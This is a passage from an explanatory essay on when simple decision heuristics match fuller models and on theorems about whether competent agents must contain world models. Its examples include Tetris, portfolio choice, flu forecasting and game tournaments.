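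Bogdan also tested a prediction of the theory on language models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. If each reasoning step acts like another cue, longer reasoning should worsen answers to questions where the model cannot estimate how good its evidence is, such as how a hospital should decide which of two patients gets its only ventilator. The comparison questions had definite answers. Seven models, including two leading commercial systems, answered 45 questions five times under each of five conditions, which ranged from no written reasoning to reasoning of unrestricted length. This produced 7,875 responses.

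Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the uncertain questions by about 17 percentage points (95% interval: 8 to 26) but caused no such drop on the comparison questions, as Bogdan had predicted in a preregistration. The effect was clear in the more capable of the mid-sized and larger models, weaker in the two leading systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models.

These results are good evidence that more reasoning can hurt on some kinds of question, but weaker evidence for the proposed cause. A dilemma like the one about the ventilator has no settled answer, so accuracy on it depends on the scoring scheme. Long reasoning could also go wrong for reasons unrelated to a model's estimate of its own reliability, such as an early mistake that later steps build on. The experiment varied how much the models wrote and did not test whether they decided by the first good cue, as take-the-best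 would.

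## Which environments let a simple rule match a fuller one

Take-the-best won in one of Gigerenzer and Brighton's two artificial environments and lost in the other, so its success must depend on properties of the environment that someone could check in advance. A simple rule can match a fuller one when one option is so much better than the other that almost any sensible weighting of the cues would pick it, or when the data are too few or too noisy to estimate good weights.

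### When the exact weights don't matter

A linear rule, such as regression, picks the option with the higher weighted total. Let $w_i$ be the weight of cue $i$, and $\Delta x_i$ the value of that cue for option A minus its value for option B. The rule picks A if

$$w_1\Delta x_1 + w_2\Delta x_2 + \dots + w_k\Delta x_k > 0.$$

Sometimes a person can tell that this sum is positive without knowing the weights. The simplest case is *dominance*, where A is at least as good as B on every cue and better on at least one. If two flats cost the same, and one is larger and closer to the station, it scores higher under any weights with the right signs. The person only needs to know the direction of each cue, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. Tallying picks the dominant option, and so does take-the-best with any cue order.

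*Cumulative dominance* also requires knowing which cues matter more. Özgür Şimşek illustrates it with two piles of coins in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (2013).

| Coin | Pile A | Pile B | Running total, A | Running total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Fifty cents | 4 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Ten cents | 2 | 1 | 12 | 9 |

Pile A does not dominate, because pile B has more fifty-cent coins. But the coins are in order of value and A's running total is ahead in every row, which is enough to show that A is worth more. To see why, rewrite the sum for three cues as

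$$(w_1-w_2)\,\Delta x_1 + (w_2-w_3)(\Delta x_1+\Delta x_2) + w_3(\Delta x_1+\Delta x_2+\Delta x_3).$$

If the weights are positive and in decreasing order, the part of each term that involves weights is never negative, and the other part is A's lead in the running total. For the coins, the terms are $0.5\times 3$, $0.4\times 2$ and $0.1\times 3$, so A is worth $2.60 more. Someone who knew only the order of the coins' values would reach the same decision.

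Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth (2005) showed in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-attribute Choice* that when there are many cues, each with the value 0 or 1, cumulative dominance is far more common than simple dominance. The table gives the chance that each kind of dominance settles the choice if every cue of both options is an independent coin toss. Two identical options count as settled.

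| Number of cues | Simple dominance | Cumulative dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72% | 97% |
| 5 | 44% | 87% |
| 10 | 11% | 67% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 49% |

With 20 unrelated cues, simple dominance almost never occurs, but the order of the cues alone still settles about half of all choices.

A third structure directly favours rules that stop at one cue. Weights are *noncompensatory* if each is larger than the sum of all the later ones, as in 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. With these weights, an option with only the first cue scores 1, and an option with only the other three scores 0.875. If every cue is 0 or 1, the later cues can never outweigh the first one that distinguishes the options, so a rule that stops there always agrees with the linear rule. The two rules can disagree if the weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.7, because the last two cues together are worth 1.5. They can also disagree if the cues are numeric,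 even with the original weights, because a lead of 1 on the second cue is worth 0.5 and outweighs a lead of 0.1 on the first, which is worth only 0.1.

### How common these structures are

Şimşek looked for all three structures in 51 natural data sets, including the 20 from the 1999 contest. They covered subjects from ecology to sport, with 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 cues each. The fuller method was a linear rule with penalties on large weights, and cross-validation set their strength. These penalties protected it against overfitting, which the regression in the 1999 contest had no protection against. Şimşek analysed each data set with its original numbers, and again after splitting every numeric cue at its median into 0 and 1.

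| | Numeric cues | Binary cues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs settled by simple dominance (mean) | 25% | 51% |
| Pairs settled by cumulative dominance (mean) | 58% | 87% |
| Pairs where the first distinguishing cue agrees with the linear rule (mean) | 83% | 93% |
| Accuracy of the one-cue rule as a share of the linear rule's (median) | 96% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the linear rule (mean) | 79% | 74% |

Strictly noncompensatory weights were rare, occurring in fewer than 1% of the fitted rules in 32 of the 51 data sets. The one-cue rule still agreed with the linear rule so often because the later cues seldom all point the same way against the first. The two rules agree on a pair as long as the later cues do not outweigh the first for that pair.

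These results show that one-cue rules can closely imitate a good linear rule, but the linear rule can itself be inaccurate. In one data set it was correct in only 55% of binary comparisons, so a heuristic that copied it perfectly would have been no better. The accuracy figures do count correct answers, but they express the heuristic's score as a percentage of the linear rule's. Splitting the cues at the median lowered the linear rule's accuracy by five percentage points on average, so the 100% in the last column means matching a less accurate rule. The one-cue rule's accuracy also varied widely around the median figure, ranging from 51% to 111% of the linear rule's with numeric cues.

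The one-cue rule also took the order and direction of its cues from the fitted linear rule. Şimşek acknowledges this and concludes that heuristics can succeed in such environments by imitating the linear rule, not that any particular heuristic will.

### Tetris and sequences of actions

Judging which of two houses costs more has no effect on the next pair, but an agent that acts repeatedly has a harder problem because each choice changes its later options. *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* (Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal, 2016) looked for the same three structures in the video game Tetris. Pieces of different shapes fall one at a time into a grid, usually 10 squares wide and 20 high. The player chooses where each piece lands, full rows disappear, and the game ends when a new piece has no room. The game has about $7\times 2^{200}$ possible states.

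In Tetris, the median number of places where a piece can go is 17. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2019) reports that discarding dominated placements reduced this median to 3, and discarding cumulatively dominated ones reduced it to 1. So at least half the time, a player who knows which features of a placement are good, and how they rank in importance, has only one placement left to consider.

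The features already encode much of the skill. Typical features are the height at which the piece lands, the number of holes in the grid afterwards and the number of switches between full and empty squares along each row. A program can calculate these only by working out what the grid will look like once the piece has landed, so it uses an exact model of each action's immediate effect, which the programmer supplied. It needs no model of which pieces will come next, because the features already reflect longer-term effects. For example, a hole does no immediate damage, but it stops the player from completing that row until the squares above it are gone, and the penalty for holes accounts for that later harm.

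Choosing good features greatly improved scores in Tetris. In 1996 a program that learned weights for two features, the number of holes and the height of the tallest column, cleared about 30 rows per game on a slightly smaller grid. Pierre Dellacherie later picked six features and set their weights by trial and error. He weighted holes four times as heavily as each of the other five features, whose weights differed only in sign. This rule, which is close to tallying, cleared an average of 660,000 rows per game. In SZ-Tetris, a restricted version of the game, a simple hand-coded player also outscored every program that learned, until Jaśkowski, Szubert and colleagues (2015) equalled it with an evolutionary search.

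In the full game, programs that searched for better weights and used two more features averaged 35 million rows. Dellacherie's figure comes from a version that ended games sooner, which explains some of the gap. But long games also magnify small differences between rules. If one rule makes a fatal mistake every 1,000 pieces and another every 10,000, the second will last ten times as long, even though the two may agree on 99.9% of placements. The 51 data sets measured agreement with a better rule on single decisions, and such agreement can be a poor guide to performance over a long sequence.

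The way a program learns its weights also matters. The learner in *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris* (Lichtenberg and Şimşek, 2019) tries each possible placement seven times in a simulator, looking up to ten pieces ahead, and records which one cleared the most rows. It then fits weights to those records, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards one another. On a 10 by 10 grid, it averaged more than 1,000 rows after learning from just three decisions. It started with eight hand-made features and a filter that removed dominated placements, and it took the direction of every feature from a controller others had already tuned.

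In a follow-up, *Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019) removed the directions of the weights, and learning slowed by an amount that surprised them. An algorithm that learned the directions first and then the sizes recovered most of the lost speed. This algorithm also practised in a perfect simulator, so its training used a complete transition function even though the finished player follows a simple rule.

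The rule suits one goal, clearing as many rows as possible when each row scores one point. Many versions of Tetris give a large bonus for clearing four rows at once. To earn it, a player has to leave a deep well open and wait for the long straight piece. Algorta and Şimşek think a linear rule is probably not the best choice under that scoring. Dellacherie's rule penalises wells, so it would work against the player.

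Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal also found simple dominance in backgammon, and they think Tetris is unlikely to be a rare case. Two games are weak evidence for a general claim, but the result shows that a long task can consist mostly of easy decisions if its goal stays fixed and someone has found features that summarise the future.

### When there is too little data for the fuller model

Dominance helps a simple rule match a fuller one even when data are unlimited. Simple rules also benefit from their lower variance when the cues predict poorly and there are few past cases per cue, but this benefit lasts only while data are scarce.

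Lichtenberg and Şimşek measured how large the training set must be before this advantage disappears. One of their tasks was to predict the progress of diabetes in 442 patients from measurements such as body mass index and blood pressure. Equal weights predicted best with training sets of up to 25 patients but fell behind with more than 40. Averaged over 13 data sets, equal weights again led on very small samples and lost their lead as the samples grew. The researchers used each whole data set to choose the cues and their directions, to imitate an expert's knowledge, which favored equal weights. The exception was apartment rents, for which the researchers guessed the directions themselves and equal weights beat the other methods at every sample size.

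Investment is the best-known example of this structure. An investor who divides money equally among $N$ assets estimates nothing. Harry Markowitz's rival method estimates each asset's expected return, volatility and correlation with the others, then calculates the best trade-off between return and risk. In *1/N*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006) compared equal division with 14 versions of the optimising approach, many of which included protection against estimation error, on seven sets of monthly returns. None consistently earned a higher return for its risk than equal division, and most traded more.

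Their example of what goes wrong has two assets with the same true return of 8% a year, the same volatility and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. Suppose the investor estimates the first return as 9% and gets everything else right. The optimal holdings are then in the ratio of

$$9 - 0.99\times 8 = 1.08 \qquad\text{to}\qquad 8 - 0.99\times 9 = -0.91.$$

These add up to 0.17, so the method puts $1.08/0.17$, or 635%, of the money into the first asset and −535% into the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it. An error of one percentage point has made a cautious portfolio reckless.

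For returns like those of US shares, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the basic optimising method would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat equal division among 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months for 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. Gigerenzer often gives the second figure as 500 years. The calculation covers only the basic method and assumes that the market's statistical properties never change, so it illustrates how bad the estimates are, not when optimisation will start to outperform equal division. DeMiguel and colleagues used equal division as a benchmark and say they do not recommend it as a strategy. They found that optimisation should do better when there are few assets, a long record, and a large true advantage over equal division.

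The replies are divided, as Collins describes in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*. In 2010 Mark Kritzman and colleagues blamed optimisation's poor results on the short samples used to estimate returns. In February 2009, just after the financial crisis, the previous five years of data implied that US shares would lose 5.66% a year while bonds earned about 3%, a forecast no investor would have accepted. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer records, or made up plausible returns, optimisation beat equal division. Later critics answered that many such results came from trying numerous methods on the same data, or from data sets with a quirk that favours optimisation. Bowei Li found that optimising rules did significantly better than equal division in no more than 10% of data sets.

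The success of a made-up but plausible forecast fits the Bayesian account of heuristics in the previous section, because the fuller model can use outside knowledge in place of the missing data. Equal division needs outside knowledge too, since somebody has to choose the list of items to divide the money among. With three share funds and two bond funds, it puts 60% into shares, but only 50% if the investor counts shares and bonds as one item each.

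An agent that serves one person also has few observations to learn from. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (Fu and Sridharan, 2026) describes a household assistant that has to work out which object a user means by a request such as "place a fruit on the table". It scores the candidates with simple heuristics, based partly on a short record of that user's habits, and it consistently beat systems that relied on large language models. But the assistant also uses a model, made up of explicit rules about how the household changes, to reason about the effects of its actions.

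### When the past is a poor guide

Adding older data helps only if they still describe the present. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated the level of flu in the United States from how often people searched for certain terms. It missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, which came outside the usual season, and after a revision it overestimated flu for most of the period from 2011 to 2013. In 2022 Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Gigerenzer and a colleague tested it against the recency heuristic, which predicts that the share of doctor visits due to flu will be the same as in the latest week with available figures. The heuristic's average error was about half that of Flu Trends.

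The rule works because flu levels usually change little from week to week, and because using only the latest observation avoids outdated assumptions. It fails at turning points. If the share of visits rises from 2% to 3% to 4%, the rule's forecast is one percentage point too low each time, when hospitals most need a warning.

Flu Trends was also a weak comparison, because it ignored the official figures that the recency heuristic uses. In 2014 David Lazer and colleagues showed that combining the search data with those figures predicted better than either did alone. A year later, a model called ARGO, which continually re-estimated the weights of both, predicted better than Flu Trends and the rule of repeating the last value. The case is therefore weak evidence against fitted models in general, although it is good evidence against one that its makers seldom updated.

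Results from forecasting competitions have shifted in the same direction. *Why we need biased AI* (Fabi and Hagendorff, 2022) cited the flu result and Spyros Makridakis's competitions to argue that complex machine learning has no clear advantage in forecasting. In the 2018 competition, which used 100,000 series of business, economic and other data, all six entries based purely on machine learning were less accurate than a simple average of standard statistical methods. The winner combined one of those statistical methods with a neural network. In the 2020 competition, which used Walmart sales, the winning entry was built on decision trees and had an error more than 20% lower than the best simple benchmark.

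By 2025 companies had trained general forecasting models, such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos-2, on huge collections of time series. On broad benchmarks these models beat the simple statistical methods on average, even for series that were not in their training data. They need little data from a new series because they have learned patterns from millions of others. A short record therefore favours a simple rule less than it used to, provided that the new series resembles something in the training data. A simple rule still has its best chance with events that have few precedents.

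### Opponents who can respond

An opponent, unlike the flu, may change course to defeat a forecaster. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2003 that simple heuristics would fail in competitive settings, writing that "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always repeats a winning throw will lose the next round to anyone who has noticed the pattern. But choosing each throw at random with equal probability is a simple rule that requires no model of the opponent and that no opponent can exploit.

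Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, answer Sterelny with a computer tournament that Leonidas Spiliopoulos and Ralph Hertwig ran in 2020. Ten strategies played one another in randomly generated games in which both players chose one action at the same time. The games covered 969 types of environment, which differed in how many actions each player had (2 to 20), whether the players' interests were opposed, unrelated or aligned, and what share of the payoffs was hidden (up to 80%).

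Level-1, one of the simplest entries, picks the action with the highest average payoff across all of the opponent's possible actions. Suppose a player's own payoffs are as follows.

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays top | 9 | 1 |
| Player plays bottom | 4 | 4 |

Level-1 plays top, for an average payoff of 5 rather than 4, without using the opponent's payoffs. The most demanding entry played a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Finding one requires both players' payoffs.

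Level-1 outperformed the Nash strategy against an even mix of opponents, against the worst of the ten opponents, and on average across all possible mixtures. An equilibrium strategy is certain to be a best response only if the opponent plays the same equilibrium, and most of these opponents did not. Missing payoffs also hurt Level-1 less, since it uses fewer of them. Level-1 can never choose a strictly dominated action (one that gives a lower payoff than some other action whatever the opponent does), because such an action also has a lower average payoff.

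A closely related rule, Dominance-1, did similarly well. It deletes the opponent's dominated actions before taking the average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cautions that this deletion is safe only for strict dominance. A weakly dominated action, which ties with another in some cases and does worse in the rest, can still be a best response to some opponent, and deleting it can change which equilibria remain.

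The tournament answers only part of Sterelny's objection, because each game was new and the players met only once, so nobody could study an opponent and adapt. One entry, Level-2, assumes that its opponent uses Level-1, but it maximizes its own payoff and does not try to harm the other player. In the table above, an opponent who wanted to hurt a Level-1 player would play right every time and leave it with 1 when it could have had 4. Level-1 also has a model of what its actions lead to, in the form of a full table of its own payoffs, and lacks only a model of the opponent.

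Competition can even create a structure that a simple rule can use. Hertwig and colleagues describe a heuristic for guessing the chance of winning a gamble from its stake $l$ and its prize $g$:

$$p = \frac{l}{l+g}.$$

For a stake of 2 and a prize of 98, the rule gives a 2% chance of winning. It relies on large prizes being hard to win, and competition tends to make them so. For example, two places might have ten items each, worth 1 apiece in the first and 4 apiece in the second. If 50 competitors can move freely between them, 10 will settle in the first and 40 in the second, because everyone then gets 1 on average. The chance of getting an item is 100% in the first place and 25% in the second, so it is inversely proportional to the item's value. In a new market, people have not yet had time to spread out, so a large prize may still be easy to win.

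The last column of this table lists the changes to watch for before relying on a simple rule.

| Property of the environment or task | Why it favours a simple rule | What removes the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Any weights with the right signs pick the same option | Cues that conflict, or whose direction is unknown |
| Cumulative dominance | The order of the cues is enough to settle the choice | An unknown order, or a new goal that changes it |
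| Noncompensatory weights and yes-or-no cues | Later cues cannot overturn the first one that distinguishes the options | Cues of similar importance, or small differences on a numeric cue |
| Low predictability and few observations per cue | Estimated weights mostly reflect accidents of the sample | More data, or reliable knowledge from similar problems |
| Slow change in the outcome, but unstable links to other cues | The latest observation is nearly right and carries no outdated assumptions | Turning points, or a fuller model that someone keeps up to date |
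| Features that summarise later consequences | Comparing immediate results replaces planning | A different goal or scoring rule |
| One-off games against unfamiliar opponents | A wrong model of the opponent can cost more than having none | Repeated play against someone who learns the rule |

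## How broad and long tasks must be before a model is forced

The recovery theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to agents that can pursue every goal up to some depth, in an environment that stays the same and where they can always try again. Each of these conditions sometimes fails in ordinary life. When one does, the theorem no longer proves that the agent must have a world model, though the agent may still need one.

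### Goals that end after one action

When the delivery robot has to be at the office after its next action, it takes the ramp. It would do the same in each of these buildings.

| Building | Ramp reaches the office | Lift reaches the office | Best action for "office next" | Best action for "depot next" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.50 | Ramp | Lift |
| Well maintained | 0.99 | 0.98 | Ramp | Lift |
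| Nearly derelict | 0.02 | 0.01 | Ramp | Lift |

Goals with alternatives don't help the observer. "Be at the office or the depot next" only accepts more places, and here every action satisfies it. A robot that is optimal for every myopic goal therefore behaves identically in all three buildings, so the observer can't tell from its choices whether the ramp works 99% of the time or 2%.

Richens and colleagues prove that, in any environment that meets their assumptions, we can't narrow down any transition probability from the choices of an agent that is optimal for every myopic goal. Such an agent needs only a list of the best action for each starting state and each set of acceptable next states. Any such list is compatible with an environment where all actions have the same effects, because every action is then equally good. A transition in that environment can have any probability from 0 to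 1.

The proof uses an environment where actions make no difference, but the result does not depend on exact ties. If the true transition probabilities are mixed, 1 part to 99, with a background that is the same for every action, every comparison between actions still favors the same one, with the margin reduced to a hundredth. The probabilities themselves can be almost anything.

Richens and colleagues conclude that no procedure can "even partially determine" the transition probabilities from a myopic agent's policy. This is true of each probability taken separately, but the agent's choices do reveal comparisons, such as that the ramp is at least as reliable as the lift. With 20 possible next states, about a million different sets of them could count as acceptable for each starting state. An agent that was optimal for every set could need to know a great many comparisons.

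Many tasks on which heuristics do well, such as judging which of two cities is larger, end as soon as the person answers. But short tasks can also force an agent to have precise knowledge. Nayebi uses lotteries to recover a probability from predictions only one step ahead. A single lottery at 50% is useless, because the typical error in the recovered probability could be as large as 0.5 even for a perfect agent, but a range of lotteries can replace the long sequences in the proof by Richens and colleagues.

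### One goal pursued indefinitely

Many machines have a single long-term goal rather than a large number of short ones. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much the best policy for such a goal reveals about its environment. The agent collects rewards that depend on which states it visits, and its policy gives one action for each state, so with $n$ states and $m$ actions there are $m^n$ possible policies.

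The observer starts out treating all possible environments as equally likely. If two actions swapped their effects in some state, the best policy would swap them too. Every policy is therefore the best one in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best shrinks the range of possible environments by a factor of $m^n$, which amounts to

$$n\log_2 m \ \text{bits}.$$

For the environment in the recovery experiment, which has 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. Its transition function consists of 1,900 independent numbers. An agent with several such goals could reveal at most that many bits through each goal, so revealing even three bits about every number would take more than 120 goals.

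The requirement is also modest because writing down the policy itself takes 46 bits, so an agent that stores only one action per state meets it. Harwood and colleagues therefore make no claim about what form the information takes. They also assume an optimal policy and an observer with no prior expectations about particular actions; someone who already knew that ramps usually beat lifts would learn less.

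### Probabilities that no goal tests

Adding goals forces an agent to know a probability only if the best action depends on it. Nayebi's Proposition 1 shows that an agent can face an unlimited variety of bets without its best action ever depending on the probability. Suppose a lift has an indicator light that starts dark. After a robot's next action, the light turns green or red and stays that colour permanently, whatever the robot does. The chance of green is 60% in one building and 90% in another. The light has only two possible futures, all green and all red, so every prediction about it belongs to one of four groups: true in both futures, true only in the green one, true only in the red one, or true in neither.

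| Futures that make the prediction true | Chance in the first building | Chance in the second building | Best bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All green only | 60% | 90% | True |
| All red only | 40% | 10% | False |
| Both | 100% | 100% | True |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | False |

The robot should bet on a prediction exactly when an all-green future would make it true. This rule is optimal in both buildings for predictions of any length, so it doesn't reveal whether the chance of green is 60% or 90%.

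The example works because the light changes only once. If it reset to dark each morning and its colour were then drawn independently, the robot could bet on green two days in a row. The chance of that is 36% in the first building and 81% in the second, so the right bets would differ. The original recovery proof relies on this kind of repetition, which is common in deliveries and card games but missing from one-time events such as an election or a company merger.

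Rare events are hard to test even when they can recur. Suppose that the ramp has a 1% chance of breaking each time the robot uses it, and that someone always repairs it. For goals of depth 101 and a perfect agent, the bound of Richens and colleagues permits an error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.01\times 0.99}{100}} \approx 0.014,$$

which is more than the probability itself. As far as the theorem goes, the robot could behave as if the ramp never broke.

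A tighter bound would not fully solve the problem. Goals of that depth allow 50 attempts, and the chance of no breakage in 50 attempts is $0.99^{50}$, or 61%. A perfect robot therefore bets on no breakages, as it would for any breakage probability up to about 0.0138. With 50 attempts, the tighter bound of Lu and colleagues still permits an error of 0.0098. Reducing the permitted error in the original theorem to a tenth of the breakage probability would require goals with a depth of almost 20,000. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited skill or foresight need to learn only the more common transitions.

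These figures understate what a perfect agent would have to know, because the proof deals with one transition at a time, while the full set of goals also includes choices between different transitions. Suppose the robot can succeed either through a breakage on its next use of the ramp or through a run of successful lift rides, where each ride has a 0.5 probability of success. It should choose six rides (probability 0.016) over the breakage (0.010), but the breakage over seven rides (0.008). From these choices, an observer who knows the lift's reliability can place the breakage probability between 0.008 and 0.016, using goals of depth 15. So an agent needs accurate knowledge of a rare event if its tasks require comparing that event with something about as unlikely, which is routine in insurance but not in delivery work.

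Rare failures can also add up. A job that needs 50 crossings without a breakage succeeds only 61% of the time if the robot uses the ramp, so a capable robot would take a safer route if it had one. But it would only need to know that the other route is safer, not how often the ramp breaks.

### Second chances and irreversible steps

An agent does not need a world model just because its task is long. Richens and colleagues give the example of a robot that must clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. This goal has no deadline. If every room always stays within reach, a robot that moves and cleans at random will complete it with probability 1, and so have zero regret, whether the list has two rooms or a thousand.

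Sub-goals carry information about probabilities when the robot can fail them permanently, as with "take the ramp and be at the office on the very next step". Environments differ in how many steps carry a risk of permanent failure. A thermostat can correct almost any error a few minutes later, while a shopper on a website has fewer chances to correct one. Lu and colleagues point out that a web task often depends on one step, such as choosing the right version of a product or submitting the order.

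Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death could have forced animals to solve either-or problems without repeated attempts, and so to acquire world models. But their theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which a dead animal cannot do. The proof therefore gives no bound on the probability that an action is fatal, although an animal has more reason to care about that probability than about most others.

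Wear causes a similar problem. If the ramp becomes more slippery each time the robot uses it, the tenth attempt is less likely to succeed than the first, and the number of successes no longer reflects one fixed probability. The observer can restore a fixed transition function by including the ramp's condition in the state. But the robot can never return to the states in which the ramp was new, so the assumption about reaching every state fails instead. Ageing bodies and opponents who learn create the same problem.

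Agents in changing environments may well need more knowledge. They have to either keep relearning, like a forecaster who always uses the latest flu figure, or understand how the changes work. Under Richens and Everitt's theorem about altered environments, agents need a causal model, which contains more than a transition function. Richens and colleagues expect that where nobody can learn a good model in advance, agents will have to keep learning as they act and will be limited by how fast they can interact with the environment.

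Two other departures from the theorem's conditions matter less. Cifuentes showed that an agent does not stop needing to encode a model just because it chooses actions partly at random or cannot see the true state.

### Competence over part of an environment

Most agents are competent at some things and not others. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) adapts the recovery theorem to such agents. In the paper, an intent is the result an agent wants an action to have. The intent of "pick up the block" is that the block ends up in the gripper. The action usually achieves this if the robot's hand is next to the block, but fails if the hand is across the room. An affordance is a state-action pair whose real result is close enough to the intended one.

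Their theorem is about agents that plan well with the actions available to them as affordances. It assumes that, on a randomly chosen task of depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is more than $\zeta$ below the best possible with probability less than $\delta$. The observer can then recover a partial world model, which covers only the affordances. Its characteristic error is

$$\phi = \frac12\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}},$$

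and much larger errors are unlikely. For tasks of depth 100 and a $\zeta$ of 0.2, $\phi$ is about 0.06. If the agent misses that standard on fewer than 10% of tasks, the chance of an error above 0.16 is at most 1.5%. The theorem gives no information about actions outside the affordances, such as reaching for a block across the room. It also assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent. This is doubtful, since a robot that misjudges one slippery block will probably fail at every task involving that block.

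A partial model can be more useful for planning than a full one. Suppose only one sequence of 5 actions completes a task, and 20 actions are available at each step. A random search needs $20^5$, or 3.2 million, tries on average. If the search considers only 5 actions at each step, it needs $5^5$, or 3,125. But if it excludes an action that the task requires, it will never succeed. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore let the search occasionally try excluded actions, and adapt how often it does so. They prove that, for sequences of length $L$, adapting the rate takes at most $e(2L+3)$ times as many tries as using the best fixed rate. In this example the factor is about 35, so the search would need at most about 110,000 tries if the 5 actions include the right ones.

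One experiment tested partial models on a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together on a table. A language model predicted the result of each action. With the full model, the search could consider any action. With the partial model, the language model first listed the actions that the current arrangement allowed, and the search considered only those. A third version used a correct list from a program. Each search could run four simulations of up to ten steps each. The table gives averages over four runs with three blocks.

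| Model | Search score | Simulations needed | Calls to the language model | Steps to finish the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | More than 4 | 40 | More than 10 |
| Partial, language model's list | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Partial, correct list | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

The advantage persisted with more blocks. When the robot acted on its plans, the partial model earned an average reward of 1.56 with five blocks, compared with 0.79 for the full model. With seven blocks, the partial model earned 0.21 and the full model −0.84.

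With three blocks, the robot finished a task using the partial model that it never finished using the full model. But the partial model did not save any calls to the language model, because making the list also takes calls. Only the correct list reduced the number of calls. There were also only four runs, and with seven blocks the partial model's reward had a standard deviation of 0.62. The full model was also a weak baseline, because it was an error-prone language model with too small a budget to explore most actions.

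The result is good evidence that a planner with little time benefits from ignoring most actions, provided it ignores the right ones. In a separate test with a perfect simulator, mistakes in the list of allowed actions ruined the search. These results don't test the recovery theorem, because the researchers supplied the world model instead of extracting it from a policy.

### How far the reward is from the action

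The regret theorems start from what an agent can already do. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about how goal-directed AI might develop, asks which environments would push a learning system towards a world model. *Convergence Towards World-Models* describes the environment as a network of variables, each depending at every step on some of the others. The system observes some variables and sets others, and its reward depends on variables that may be some distance away in the network.

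If the reward depends on a variable that the system sets directly, the system needs to know nothing else. If the variable it sets is one step away from the rewarded variable, the other influences on the rewarded variable also matter. Suppose each variable has three influences and no two variables share any. The system then has to allow for 2 influences besides its own action at one step, 8 at two steps, and 242 at five. A system also doesn't know at first which variables affect its reward, so Ruthenis expects it to learn as many regularities as it can.

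Ruthenis uses "world model" for any set of learned correlations, which is looser than the three senses in the background section, although the fully developed version is a model that the system consults. In this account, a heuristic is a rule that triggers an action when part of the model meets some condition. Early heuristics respond to raw observations, while later ones can respond to what the system has inferred, as when a chess grandmaster recognises an opponent's tactic and plays a memorised reply. A heuristic may therefore depend on a world model instead of replacing one.

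The argument is informal, and distance is a poor measure of how much an agent must know. Ruthenis accepts that some influences may reliably cancel out, so a simpler model is enough. Feedback is a bigger problem for the argument. An outfielder starts running several seconds before a high ball lands, but the gaze heuristic lets the player keep correcting instead of working out the effects of speed, spin and wind. The figure of 242 applies to a system that must commit in advance. Memory can also replace a model if new situations resemble ones for which the agent has stored a good response.

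Learning every regularity isn't always worthwhile, either. When data are scarce, estimating a weak influence can make predictions worse, as happened in the contests between take-the-best and regression. Ruthenis's account also suggests why a system might stop learning early. A rule may control a variable that is closer to the system's actions than the true source of reward is, and that usually rises and falls with that source. If this rule already earns most of the available reward, a later rule that targets the true source adds little and may never displace it. Ruthenis uses this to explain how a system could end up with the wrong goal, but it also means that the pressure to extend the model can fade long before the model is complete.

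### Whether the two sets of results conflict

When take-the-best was compared with regression, both methods had few cases to learn from, and neither came close to perfect accuracy. The regret theorems apply to agents that already achieve a stated share of the best possible performance over many goals. The claim that a fitted model is often a poor way to answer one question from scarce data is therefore compatible with the claim that a broadly competent agent's policy contains the information in a transition function.

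*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that decisions based on a world model's prediction can be no better than the best decisions made directly from the same inputs, because the prediction is itself calculated from those inputs. A rule that consults no world model can therefore be just as good in principle, though the proof does not show which kind of rule is easier to learn.

These heuristics fall outside the recovery theorem because each case involves a single question or a single goal, so the observer cannot watch the choice change as the goal changes. The difference in performance explains less. Take-the-best was right 71% of the time, so its failure rate was at most 0.29, even if a perfect judge would have got every case right. The theorem gives useful bounds at a failure rate of 0.5, and even at 0.9 if the goals are deep enough. Some heuristics are also close to perfect.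 When one option dominates another, for example, tallying makes the same choice as the best linear rule.

The bets on the coloured light show that having many goals is not enough either. Recharging the battery helps with almost any task, so a robot that recharges reveals little about its environment, however many goals it has. The theorem requires goals whose best action switches at different values of the same probability.

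A heuristic can meet the theorem's conditions. The either-or goals in the recovery proof can be set up with 50 attempts at the ramp and a threshold of $k$ successes. The rule "Leave by the ramp if $k$ is 40 or more" is then optimal for every one of these goals, and it is as simple as any rule in the psychological literature. But the number 40 reflects the ramp's 80% success rate, so the rule contains part of a recoverable world model, although the robot consults no model when it uses the rule. An agent could run entirely on such rules and still satisfy the theorem's conditions.

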